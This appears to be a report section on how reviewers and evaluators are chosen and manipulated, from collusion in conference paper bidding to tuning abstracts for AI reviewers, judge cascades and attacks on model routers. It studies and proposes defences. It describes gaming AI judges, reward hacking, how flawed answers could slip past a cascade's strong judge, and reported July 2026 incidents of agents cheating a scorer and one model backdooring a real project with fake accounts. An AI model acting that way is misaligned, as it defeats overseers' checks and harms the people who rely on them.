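As Jecmen, Shah and colleagues point out in *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment* (2022), conferences collect bids to help give reviewers suitable papers. Abolishing bids would sacrifice some of that benefit, though the TPDP data suggest that the loss may be modest. The workshop gave text and bids equal weight, and Saveski and colleagues estimated that reviewers would have reported more expertise if text had counted for 75% to 90%. Above 90%, the estimates were too uncertain to show what would happen without bids.

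Jecmen, Shah and colleagues report in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) that some conferences keep bidding but ignore bids from reviewers who make too few positive ones. A colluder can get around this by also bidding on papers that genuinely interest them. Wu and colleagues developed an assignment system that withstood dishonest bids in tests on synthetic data, even when several people colluded, but it depends on the text being honest.

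**Mutual reviews.** In 2021, AAAI banned 2-cycles, in which two authors review each other's papers. In 2026 it used a penalty instead, which removed all 2-cycles based on mutual bids. In a test on 2,446 computer science papers, Cui and colleagues found that the penalty reduced match quality by less than 0.2%.

A ban on 2-cycles also achieves little on its own. In Xing and Brian's simulation, it lowered the success rate of a simple pair's bids only from 31% to 26%. The ban applies only if both bids succeed, which would happen about 10% of the time if they were independent, and even then it has to block only one of the two reviews. If only one partner gets the other's paper, the other can return the favour at the next conference. A ring of three can also avoid the ban if each member reviews the next member's paper.

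*Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues, 2022) studies a method that solves a different problem by stopping reviewers from helping their own papers by marking down competitors. The method divides authors into groups who review only papers from outside their own group, and the conference ranks each group's papers separately. Two authors in different groups can still trade favourable reviews.

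Longer reviewer profiles made manipulation much less successful in the tests by Hsieh and colleagues. But requiring at least ten papers per profile would be hard on new researchers, who may not have that many, and would include old work in the profiles of reviewers who have changed fields.

A conference that uses the mean match between a submission and a reviewer's papers needs to require a minimum number of papers, because reviewers can otherwise raise their mean by removing papers that match poorly. It could instead use a high percentile, which might be the third-best match for a reviewer with ten papers. An abstract written to resemble just one of those papers would then gain nothing, but without a minimum, the reviewer could keep only the papers that match. Replacing the maximum with either measure would probably make some honest assignments worse, because the maximum has given more accurate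 scores.

### Detecting colluders

None of these rules shows who is colluding. Jecmen and colleagues (2024) tested whether existing fraud detection programs could find collusion rings from bids and authorship alone. They added artificial rings to real bids from 596 reviewers at AAMAS 2021, an AI conference, and to synthetic bids for 2,483 reviewers.

When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best program's list of suspects overlapped with the true ring by 31% on average. The overlap is the number of people on both lists divided by the number on either, so if a program named ten suspects and five were in the ring, it would be 5 out of 15, or 33%. Detection is hard partly because groups of honest reviewers may also bid on many of each other's papers. No program detected the rings that bid more cautiously, and these rings still got to review up to 30% of their members' papers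 in one dataset and 24% in the other.

Xing and Brian tested four kinds of detector and reported an F1 score for each. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged reviewers who are colluding, with recall, the share of colluders whom the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

No detector scored above 0.322, where 1 means flagging every colluder and nobody else. The simulated conference had 9,000 reviewers, 5% of whom colluded, and the researchers let each detector wrongly flag 5% of honest reviewers. That means about 450 colluders and 428 false alarms. A detector scoring 0.322 would catch about 168 colluders (37%), and only 28% of the reviewers it flagged would be guilty. With that many false alarms, even a detector that caught all 450 would score just 0.68, so 0.322 is better than it looks, but it is still far too low to justify punishing anyone.

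The best score came from a detector that looks for short cycles, used against colluders who hid their dishonest bids among genuine ones. Hiding the bids made the colluders easier to catch than bidding openly, which gave a score of 0.156, because bidding on more papers made them more likely to form accidental cycles with honest authors. Against larger rings whose members each bid on only one other member's paper, the same detector scored 0.032, worse than the 0.05 that random flagging would achieve. Each detector used a single kind of evidence, and Xing and Brian expect a combination to do better, because hiding from one detector can expose a colluder to another.

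In August 2026, Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues proposed in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* to look for collusion in the results of the reviews instead of in the bids. The method borrows from Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions, which measure a bidder's influence by calculating the outcome without that bidder. Their program removes a suspected group's reviews, recalculates which papers the conference would accept, and counts how many of the group's own papers would no longer be accepted. It also checks whether the group lowered competitors' scores and whether reviewers disagreed unusually strongly about the group's papers.

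The program then repeats the calculation for random groups of the same size. If 4 of 999 random groups have at least as large an effect, the *p*-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.5%. This is below the suggested threshold of 1%, so the program flags the group being tested. It finds groups to test by looking for reviewers with similar research profiles.

Rabinovitz and colleagues report high sensitivity on data from ICLR 2021, but they had to add the collusion artificially. The public data also omit reviewers' identities, so the researchers used each submission as a stand-in for a reviewer. Their method assumes that most reviewers are honest and that colluders work in related fields, so it could miss colluders with false profiles. The comparison with random groups is another weakness, because honest specialists may favour their own area, as Li found for grant reviewers, and could stand out without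 colluding.

With error rates like these, a flag can justify an investigation or a change of reviewer, but not a ban. Jecmen and colleagues suggest that a conference could avoid assigning flagged reviewers to each other's papers. An honest reviewer flagged by mistake would then miss a paper they wanted to review, which is much less harmful than being falsely accused of fraud.

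## AI-written papers and AI reviewers, 2025 and 2026

Conference organisers designed these defences for papers written and reviewed by people. By 2026, language models were doing much of the writing and reviewing. An author can have a model draft the abstract, pick the references or write the whole paper, and a reviewer may paste the result into another model. AI authorship could make steering easier, but steering would be pointless if the same model reviewed every paper, because there would be no choice of evaluator to influence.

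### What changes when software writes the paper

So far, AI has mainly reduced the work that steering takes. Hsieh and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite abstracts without supervision to reach a chosen reviewer, but a patient human author could have made the same edits. The reduced effort matters because steering usually gains little. In Xing and Brian's simulation, a colluding pair raised its chance of acceptance by roughly three percentage points, which would hardly justify a week of editing for one paper. Across 100 machine-written papers, the same gain would mean about three extra acceptances.

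A language model can't supply a colluding reviewer, though, and without one the author has to guess which strangers will like the paper. Software might eventually help with that guess. Some journals publish signed reviews, so a program could read all of a candidate reviewer's signed reviews and estimate how lenient that person is, much as patent analytics companies do with examiners' grant records. This is speculation about what is feasible, and authors are not known to do it.

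No AI-written paper is publicly known to have steered the choice of its reviewers. The survey by Wang and colleagues draws on 230 publications and institutional records, and the kinds of manipulation it lists include hidden instructions, flattering framing and repeated revision in response to an evaluator's feedback. All of these are ways to influence whoever reviews the paper. There is also no public evidence that paper-writing systems choose a venue, keywords or suggested reviewers to get a friendlier evaluator. The systems in the survey develop ideas, run experiments, write manuscripts and answer reviewers, and the person running them may still fill in the submission form. But journals rarely learn why an author chose a keyword, so this kind of steering could easily go unreported.

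A paper-writing system influences the selection anyway, because it writes the title, the abstract and the reference list. As a side effect, it could make matching worse for everyone. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite whole papers and found that the new versions were 6.5% more similar to each other than the originals were. In the telescope study, Amado Olivo and colleagues found that distinctive words were the best guide to the right expert. If many authors use the same few models and their vocabulary converges, matching software may have fewer distinctive words to use, although nobody has tested this on a real assignment.

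Invented references could also lead an editor to invite the wrong reviewer. Retraction Watch (2026) cites an estimate that one in 277 papers indexed in PubMed, the main database of medical research, contains fabricated references. These can name real people as authors. For example, a paper in a Springer Nature journal cited a nonexistent work by Ivan Oransky, Retraction Watch's co-founder. An editor who looks for reviewers in the reference list might invite someone like him because of work he never did. This steering would be accidental and would probably backfire, because the supposed author is especially well placed to spot the fake reference.

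### The medical ethics retraction

The closest thing to a documented case is an article about AI in the pharmaceutical industry, which the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted in May 2026. Its only author was a high school student in Massachusetts. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives as reasons "evidence of peer review manipulation" and references that do not exist. It adds that the author used generative AI to find and understand sources, did not declare this, and did not check the references properly.

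The public record does not show how the author or anyone else manipulated the review. The notice says only that someone alerted the journal to the possibility while it was investigating the references. A spokeswoman for the publisher, BMJ Group, declined to give Retraction Watch more details. The manipulation could have involved an invented reviewer, as in Hyung-In Moon's case, or a real one with a hidden tie to the author, either of which would be steering. It could equally have been an instruction hidden in the manuscript, which would be persuasion.

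The case can't be counted as one in which an AI-written paper determined who reviewed it, because the notice doesn't say that AI wrote the article and doesn't clearly connect the use of AI with the manipulated review. The same journal retracted a different article in July 2026 over fake AI-generated references. Leiter Reports' *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026) mentions doubts about the claimed employer of that article's author, but no manipulation of the review.

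### Rewording an abstract for an AI reviewer

There is much better evidence that authors can influence an AI reviewer's opinion. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, built a program that changes only a paper's abstract. It writes four new versions, has an AI reviewer rate each one six times, and keeps the best version if its average rating beats the current abstract's. It normally runs five rounds, for a total of 20 abstracts and 120 reviews. For a ten-page conference paper, this took about five minutes and cost about $1.

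The main test used 80 papers that conferences had rejected, half written by people and half by AI. The program rewrote each abstract in three ways: paraphrasing it without changing the meaning, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's claims. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the average of eight new ratings was higher than before and the increase was statistically significant at the 5% level. About 38% of attacks succeeded, taking the best of the three methods. Successful attacks raised the rating on a ten-point scale by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 points with GPT 5.4 Mini.

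Each of the three methods had a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, so luck could account for at most about 15% of papers. The effect is therefore real, though 38% probably overstates how often the rewriting itself made the difference. The result is weaker for journals. On 20 papers from *Nature Communications*, using only the fresh-abstract method, the attack succeeded for four papers with Gemini and one with GPT. One success in 20 is the rate expected by chance. Li and colleagues suggest that the abstract matters less there because the papers are more than twice as long. Both reviewers were small, cheap models, and stronger ones may be harder to influence.

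Authors could always polish an abstract, but this attack lets them have 20 versions rated six times each, which they couldn't ask of a human reviewer. Its success seems to depend on feedback. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that ordinary paraphrasing barely raised AI reviewers' scores, while paraphrases chosen using those scores raised them at all five conferences tested. Baumann and colleagues raised scores by 0.45 points with a single rewrite, but they had given the rewriting model an AI review of the original paper.

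The abstract-rephrasing study changed reviewers' scores but not their selection. The same AI reviewer rated each paper before and after the rewrite, so *p′* equals *p* in the gain formula and the whole effect is persuasion, the second sum. The study's connection with steering is an inference. Matching software also uses the abstract, so rewriting it to raise an AI reviewer's score would also change the paper's similarity score with every person in the pool. Those changes would be haphazard because the rewriting program doesn't target any particular reviewer. Since some matching models are public, an author could make the changes deliberate by having the program optimise the similarity score as well. Li and colleagues did not test this.

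### Authors who could refuse AI-assisted reviewers

At ICML 2026, authors could influence what kind of reviewer they got by ticking a box. The conference's organisers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) announced two policies in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* because researchers disagreed strongly about AI in peer review. The conservative policy banned any use of language models by reviewers. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

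Authors could demand the conservative policy or accept either policy, but they could not demand the permissive one. According to Dudík and colleagues, authors demanded the conservative policy for 7,041 of 23,918 main-track papers, or 29.4%. The assignment process then matched papers with reviewers whose own preferences were compatible, so the authors' answer helped determine who reviewed their paper. If they demanded the conservative policy, any of them who were also reviewers had to be willing to work without AI themselves.

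The organisers also ran an experiment on papers whose authors accepted either policy, randomly moving 1,686 to the conservative policy and leaving 15,191 under the permissive one. ICML accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. In a second test, the organisers randomly assigned a policy to reviewers who were happy with either, then compared reviews of the same paper. Across 940 papers, the average scores under the two policies differed by 0.002 points.

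An author who chose the conservative policy to improve the odds of acceptance therefore gained little or nothing. Given the number of papers, the 95% interval for the difference in acceptance rates runs from about 1.7 percentage points against the conservative policy to 2.7 in its favour. A small advantage is still possible, but it would be much smaller than the gap between a friendly reviewer and a hostile one.

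The experiment is weaker evidence about AI assistance itself, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a use that their policy prohibited. Dudík and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. It classified as human-written 59% of the reviews of papers moved to the conservative policy and 37% of the reviews of papers left under the permissive one. So the policy seems to have changed AI involvement in only about a fifth of reviews. If AI help raised a reviewer's score by 0.1 points, average scores under the two policies would differ by only about 0.02 points, too little for the experiment to detect.

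An earlier estimate suggests a slight difference. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study of ICLR 2024 in which the AI-assisted review had the higher score in 53.4% of pairs. That study was not randomized, and reviewers who use AI may differ from those who don't, but an effect of that size would be consistent with the ICML results.

ICML enforced the conservative policy by hiding instructions in each PDF, a trick some authors had used on reviewers. The instructions told any language model that read the file to include two odd phrases in the review. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that most models followed them more than 80% of the time in tests before the submission deadline. The organisers caught 398 reviewers who had their own papers at the conference, and rejected 497 of those papers. Judging by the survey, they missed most of the reviewers who broke the rule,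 so authors who demanded a human reviewer could not be sure of getting one.

### When one model reads every paper

If a single model evaluates every submission, it will get each paper whatever the author does. Every *p′* − *p* in the gain formula is therefore zero, and so is the gain from steering. The author can't steer the assignment by citing a reviewer, suggesting a friend or finding a partner to bid. The model's ratings may still vary between runs, but an author can't choose a favorable one unless the venue allows resubmission.

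Two conferences have come close to this arrangement. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for AI-generated research, sent every submission to the same panel of three AI reviewers, and human experts then read the papers that scored above 4.0. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI 2026 used one AI system to review all the main-track papers it sent for full review. Those papers also had human reviewers, so authors could still try to influence which people read their work.

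If a venue uses several models and chooses which one reviews each paper, authors can again steer that choice. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, GPT gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. If a conference assigned papers to models by subject area or length, a label that sent a paper to GPT instead of Claude could add more than a point to its score. A conference can avoid this by sending every paper to all its models, or by adjusting scores for each model's leniency.

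In a study by Baumann and colleagues, AI reviewers' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). The correlation with human scores isn't far below the 0.19 that Arbuzov and colleagues estimated for two readings of the same ICLR paper, so a model may predict one human reviewer's score almost as well as another human reviewer would. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different years and used different methods.

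In a larger study from December 2026, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). The panel agreed with human ratings only about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, and its eight reviews together left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. Letting the models read each other's reviews brought their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ones.

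Wei and colleagues also had nine models decide whether to accept each paper. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Part of that gap is expected because the conferences based their decisions on the human reviews. The study measures agreement with people, who can be wrong, and its main count of missed weaknesses does not credit models for problems that only they found.

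Human reviewers may be becoming more alike too. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) compares the individual criticisms in reviews of the same paper and finds that they overlap more than they used to, even among reviews that a detector doesn't flag as AI-generated. If reviewers come to share opinions as well as criticisms, a submission will gain less by steering the choice of reviewer, but reviewers' ratings still differ so much that this seems unlikely to happen soon.

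### Reviewer-shopping or tuning for a model

One view is that AI review would end reviewer-shopping, because a conference that relied on it would have no collusion rings, stolen identities or hostile bids to worry about. Whether journals and conferences will rely on AI review depends partly on its quality. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, conclude that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid human experts by every measure they could construct.

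In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Heng Li (2026) disputes this. He objects that King and Worthington used ChatGPT to judge reviews by another AI model, and that the former editors they consulted hadn't read the papers as closely as a reviewer would. He found no study of how AI reviews affect an ordinary review process, in which authors have to answer every comment. In a survey, AAAI's authors preferred the AI reviews on most criteria but complained about nitpicking and weak judgment of the big picture.

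The opposing view is that authors would stop trying to steer their papers to a favorable reviewer and start tuning them for a known model. The same formula supports it. Suppose a phrase raises one evaluator's chance of approving a paper from 50% to 60% and has no effect on anyone else. If that evaluator gets a tenth of the papers, the phrase adds one percentage point to the author's chance of approval. If the evaluator is a model that reads every paper, the phrase adds ten points. With a single evaluator, authors gain nothing from steering, but they gain as much as possible from persuasion.

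AI reviews also have patterns that an author could learn about. Baumann and colleagues found the phrase "how does the method handle" in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while no phrase appeared in the human reviews of even 1% of papers. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that AI reviewers keep finding weaknesses beyond page 30, where human reviewers raise almost no concerns. An author who knew this might cut the appendix to give the model less to criticise, but this would leave out details that other researchers need. Whether cutting the appendix would raise the score is untested.

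Keeping the model's identity secret would help only a little. When Li and colleagues tested their abstracts on a different model or with different instructions, the attacks usually succeeded less often, but the successful ones raised scores by about as much as before. In the January 2026 paraphrasing study, attacking models that weren't among the reviewers also raised scores. The agreement between models makes it pointless to choose among them, and it also allows a trick that works on one to work on others.

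The evidence favours the second view, at least for the models tested so far. Tuning is also open to far more people than collusion, since it costs a dollar and doesn't require a friend on the committee. That makes it fairer in one respect, and if a venue has a fixed number of places and everyone tunes their abstract, most of the advantage should cancel out, but not all of it. More than half of the attacks on papers the AI reviewer had clearly rejected succeeded, compared with fewer than 30% of those on borderline papers, so tuning may help weak papers catch up with better ones. Some of that difference could be chance, because a paper that happened to draw harsh ratings the first time would tend to do better on a second reading anyway. Spending more may also help. Li and colleagues spent about 17 times as much on one paper that had resisted the standard attack, and raised its rating by roughly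 another point.

Even if a conference hasn't officially adopted AI review, an author can tune the abstract for the models that some reviewers will use and still try to influence which people are chosen. Baumann and colleagues report that a detector classified 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, and that at least 8,015 of the 19,490 papers received such a review. At ICML 2026, an author with a tuned abstract would also have had a reason to accept the permissive policy, because it made AI involvement in the reviews more likely.

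## AI judges and routers that read a submission's description of itself

Companies that train and test language models produce far more answers than people can check, so they use other models as judges. Strong judges are expensive, and specialised ones are reliable only in their specialty. Some systems therefore use several judges and choose between them with a router, a program that reads an input and decides which model or person should handle it.

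A model can steer the choice of its own judge only if the router reads the model's answer or something else the model controls. Three designs differ on this point:

| Design | What determines the evaluator | Can the submission's author affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate judge for each type of task | The request that the model is answering | No, unless the author also writes the request |
| A cheap judge that passes doubtful cases to a stronger one | The request and the answers | Yes, through how certain the answer looks |
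| Code reviewers chosen by file | The list of files that a change touches | Partly, through where the author puts the code |

### A judge for each type of task

*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method from Meta that uses a "mixture of judges". Developers first sort the training prompts, the requests the model will answer, into types of task. Xu and colleagues used five: general chat, following instructions, maths and coding, answers that users like, and harmful requests. Developers can sort the prompts while collecting them, or give a language model a definition of each type and have it sort them.

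The model then writes several answers to each prompt, and the judges for that type of task check them. For maths, a simple program checks whether the answer is correct. For general chat, language models look for factual errors and for refusals to answer harmless questions. In one version of the method, the reward for an answer is

reward = *r* if the answer passes every judge, and 0 otherwise

where *r* is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the answer is better than a reference answer. Training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

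This design picks the judges based only on the task prompt. The model doesn't write that prompt, so nothing in its answer can change which judges are picked.

The model can still exploit the judges it gets. Xu and colleagues compared their method with PPO, a standard way to train a model on a reward. After a certain point in PPO training, the model's scores on two coding tests fell sharply. The researchers attribute the drop to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task.

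The design's weak point is how requests are sorted by task type. If the developers filed a harmful request under general chat, a judge that looks for needless refusals might mark down a model for correctly refusing. That would be the developers' mistake, not steering by the model. The protection against steering would weaken if a model wrote its own training prompts, because it would control the text that determines the task type. The protection would disappear if the model labelled its own answers, much as companies can label their own products under the EU's AI Act.

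Other systems avoid choosing a judge. *JudgeBlender* (2024) tested how well models rate search results, found no single best judge, and combines the ratings from several models or several differently worded instructions. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains one judge on many kinds of task, rewarding it for reaching the right verdict and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. Neither approach lets a submission steer the choice of judge, but when there is only one judge, a trick that works on it works on every type of task. The same would be true at a conference where one AI model reviewed every paper.

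### A cheap judge that passes on doubtful cases

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a judge cascade that starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one only when necessary. Each case consists of a question and two answers, and the judge predicts which answer people would prefer. Mistral-7B, a small model, goes first. If its confidence is below a set threshold, the case moves to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the system gives no verdict. These models are now old, but the method works with any list of judges.

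Jung and colleagues measure a model's confidence by imitating a group of people. They typically ask the model for its verdict five times, showing it a different set of example judgments each time, and average the probabilities it gives. If the imitated people disagree, the confidence is low.

The method sets its thresholds using comparisons that people have already judged, 500 in the main tests. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step while the judge's rate of disagreement with people stays safely below a limit. Suppose 200 of the 500 comparisons pass a threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 20 of those 200. The observed rate is 10%, but the true rate could be higher, so the method uses an upper estimate of about 13%. If the limit is 15%, the threshold is acceptable and the method tries a lower one.

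Jung and colleagues tested the cascade on real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. When the researchers set a target of 85% agreement, the cascade met it in 91% of 1,000 random trials, though it gave a verdict on only 63% of the comparisons. GPT-4 supplied 17.5% of those verdicts, and the two cheaper models the rest.

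The first judge in the cascade reads both submitted answers, and its confidence in its verdict determines whether a stronger judge sees them. A model that writes one of the answers can therefore influence which judges evaluate it, although the rival answer also affects the first judge's confidence.

The design depends on detecting when the cheap judge might be wrong, and the usual confidence measures are poor at this. Jung and colleagues measured Mistral-7B's confidence by the probability it assigned to its own verdict. On one set of chatbot answers, that confidence differed from the model's actual accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points, and the gap for GPT-4 was 22 points. Having the models imitate several people reduced the gaps to about 8 and 10 points.

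They also checked whether superficial features affected which cases the system declined to judge. Neither the relative length of the two answers nor the number of words they shared made a significant difference. People disagreed with each other more about the cases the system declined, which suggests those cases really were harder. In another test, the answers came from models whose answers hadn't been used to set the thresholds, and the cascade still met its target more than 90% of the time.

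These results are encouraging for ordinary answers. But the mathematical guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the thresholds, and none of these tests used answers written to mislead the cheap judge. An answer from an unfamiliar model is a much easier test than an answer someone has adapted to the cascade.

### If flawed answers look certain

An example with invented figures shows how much damage such answers could do. For simplicity, suppose that each judge accepts or rejects one answer at a time. The cascade receives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are flawed, and the strong judge wrongly accepts 10% of the flawed answers it sees. Now suppose that half of the flawed answers change so that the cheap judge confidently accepts them instead of passing them on:

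| What happens to the 200 flawed answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge confidently rejects | 30 | 30 |
| Cheap judge confidently accepts | 20 | 120 |
| Strong judge rejects | 135 | 45 |
| Strong judge accepts | 15 | 5 |
| **Wrongly accepted in total** | **35 (17.5%)** | **125 (62.5%)** |

Assuming the cascade judges all 800 sound answers correctly, its overall error rate rises from 3.5% to 12.5%, even though the strong judge and the number of flawed answers are unchanged.

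More generally, let *b* be the share of flawed answers that the cheap judge confidently accepts, *e* the share it passes on, and *s* the share of those that the strong judge wrongly accepts. Then

share of flawed answers accepted = *b* + *e* × *s*

If a share *m* of the flawed answers moves from *e* to *b*, the total rises by *m* × (1 − *s*). Here the increase is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percentage points. Improving the strong judge lowers *s*, which increases the gain from avoiding that judge.

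Steering accounts for 15 of the 45 points, and persuasion for the other 30. At first the cheap judge decided a quarter of the flawed answers and accepted 40% of those. Moving another half of the flawed answers to it from a judge that accepts 10% adds 15 points. The other 30 points come from the cheap judge now accepting 80% of the flawed answers it decides, up from 40%. The two effects are harder to separate in practice in a cascade than at a journal, where an editor picks the reviewer before the reviewer reads the paper, because in a cascade the same model both judges the answer and decides whether another judge should.

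The manipulation would also look like an improvement to an operator who watched only the bill. If the cheap judge decides 100 sound answers as well, the strong judge's workload falls from 250 cases to 150, a 40% saving.

To catch this, the operator could also send a random 10% of the cheap judge's confident verdicts to the strong judge. The strong judge would overturn about two wrong acceptances before the change and about 11 after it. With random checks, as with the lotteries that conferences use, an author can't be sure of avoiding a particular evaluator. The checks cost much less than using the strong judge for everything.

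A model wouldn't need to plan any of this. If a developer trained it on the cascade's verdicts, flawed answers would usually fail if they reached the strong judge but pass if they looked certain to the cheap one. Training would then make the model more likely to write flawed answers that look certain. This is an inference from how the training works, but the coding results with PPO show that models can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses in this way.

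### Code reviewers chosen by file

Software projects can choose reviewers by a simpler rule. On GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, a project can list the owners of each part of its code. When someone proposes a change, GitHub automatically asks the owners of the affected files to review it. GitHub's *Introducing code owners* (2017) gives the example of a project where one group reviews changes to JavaScript files and someone else reviews changes to the documentation.

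The rule chooses reviewers by the names and locations of the changed files. It ignores what the new code does and how its author describes it, so calling a risky change a "small fix" won't bring in a different reviewer. But the author decides which files to change and can look up their owners before opening the pull request. A developer who could put a new function in either of two folders could choose the one with the more lenient owner. This is harder than changing a keyword on a conference paper, because the code has to work wherever the author puts it.

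The list of owners is a file in the project, so an author might try to edit it and name a friend as an owner. The edit can't affect the review of the pull request that contains it, because the platform uses the version of the list already in the project. The edit could affect later reviews if someone approved it, so GitHub's *About code owners* advises projects to give the list its own owner.

The project's settings can leave other gaps. An owner's approval is required only if the project's administrators make it so. If a file has several owners, one owner's approval is enough, so an author may need to convince only the most lenient. If a folder has no owner, anyone with permission to change the project's code can approve changes there.

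The same rules apply if the author is an AI agent. An agent that can read the project could look up the owners as easily as a person and compare many possible places for its code much faster.

### Attacks on routers that choose who does the work

Routers are more commonly used to choose which model answers a question than to choose judges. They send easy questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model, and one company that sells this service claims to save its customers up to 98%. Users have a reason to steer these routers, since they may get a better answer for the same price.

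In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) tested four open-source routers that score how complex a question is. They set each router to send about half of the questions to the stronger of two models. Adding an instruction to treat the question as complex didn't work well. They then used an automated search to find short strings of text that raised the router's score, and put the same string in front of every question.

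Depending on the router and the type of question, 73% to 100% of the questions that would have gone to the weaker model now went to the stronger one. No questions moved from the stronger model to the weaker one. On school maths problems, where the stronger model was much better, the share of correct answers rose from 44–50% to 63–67%.

The attack also worked on routers that the strings weren't designed for, including commercial ones. Most of the strings looked like gibberish, which a filter could detect, but Shafran and colleagues also found natural-looking strings that got past such a filter. They suggest that operators look for users whose questions reach the expensive model unusually often.

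A router can also choose badly when nobody attacks it. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested routers on harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mistral-7B as the weak one. Most went to Mistral-7B, which complied with all of them, while GPT-4o refused every one that was in plain language. A router that assigned judges by complexity could make the same mistake and send a short, dangerous answer to the cheapest judge, because a task can be easy and still need a careful model.

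*RerouteGuard* (2026) lists higher costs, worse answers and harmful responses among the dangers of attacks on routers. It also points out that any defence has to be cheap, because routers are meant to save money. Defences for judge cascades have to be cheap for the same reason.

One defence is to keep untrusted text out of the routing decision. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends that a router use information the application controls, such as the declared type of task, the user's account level and a fixed list of safety rules. It also warns that if a router is trained on its own past decisions, an attacker could gradually bias it by sending many questions chosen for that purpose.

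Meta's mixture of judges largely follows this advice, because the developers control the task types. A cascade can't follow it fully, because it has to read an answer to determine whether it is a doubtful case.

These studies look at choosing a model to answer a question, so they only partly apply to choosing a judge. They show that a small program that reads untrusted text can be easy to fool, which is a problem for any router. But the main attack sent questions to a stronger model, while someone submitting a flawed answer would want to keep it with a weaker judge. The answer would also have to win that judge's approval. Putting strange text before a question did little harm to the replies, although one model's output included a complaint about "a jumbled mix of characters" before the answer. A judge might count such text against a submission.

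Shafran and colleagues mention one possible attack on evaluators. If a system checks content with several models that each specialise in one type of harm, an author might steer harmful content away from the model that would recognise it. They left this for future work.

AI agents face a similar problem when they choose a tool or another agent for a job. If they choose based on developers' descriptions, a developer can try to attract more work by changing the description. This would be steering in the sense used here only if the job were to evaluate a submission and the submission's author could write or change the evaluator's description.

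### Agents that targeted their evaluators

In two incidents in July 2026, AI agents tried to influence people or programs judging their work, but neither incident involved choosing an evaluator.

The first involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test. They were supposed to work separately but communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident with staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and summarises the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat throughout the test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept their cheating. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging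 Face incident*, METR traced the motive to a wish to understand how the scoring program worked.

The agents aimed to learn about their evaluator and deceive it, but they didn't try to replace it. By this report's definitions, that is closer to persuasion than to steering, and it resembles tuning an abstract for a known AI reviewer.

The second incident happened during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The agents had internet access, and Mythos 5 was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

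In the most serious case, described by AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. One account posed as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm.

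The fake review is the closest that either incident comes to steering. Hyung-In Moon similarly wrote reviews of his own papers under other names. But journals treated Moon's false reviewers as real evaluators, while this account only commented in a public discussion and the maintainer still made the decision. The account's review wouldn't have satisfied GitHub's code-owner rule, because code owners need permission to change the project's code. The model found the project through a keyword and wrongly believed that it was connected to the test, rather than picking it because its maintainer seemed lenient.

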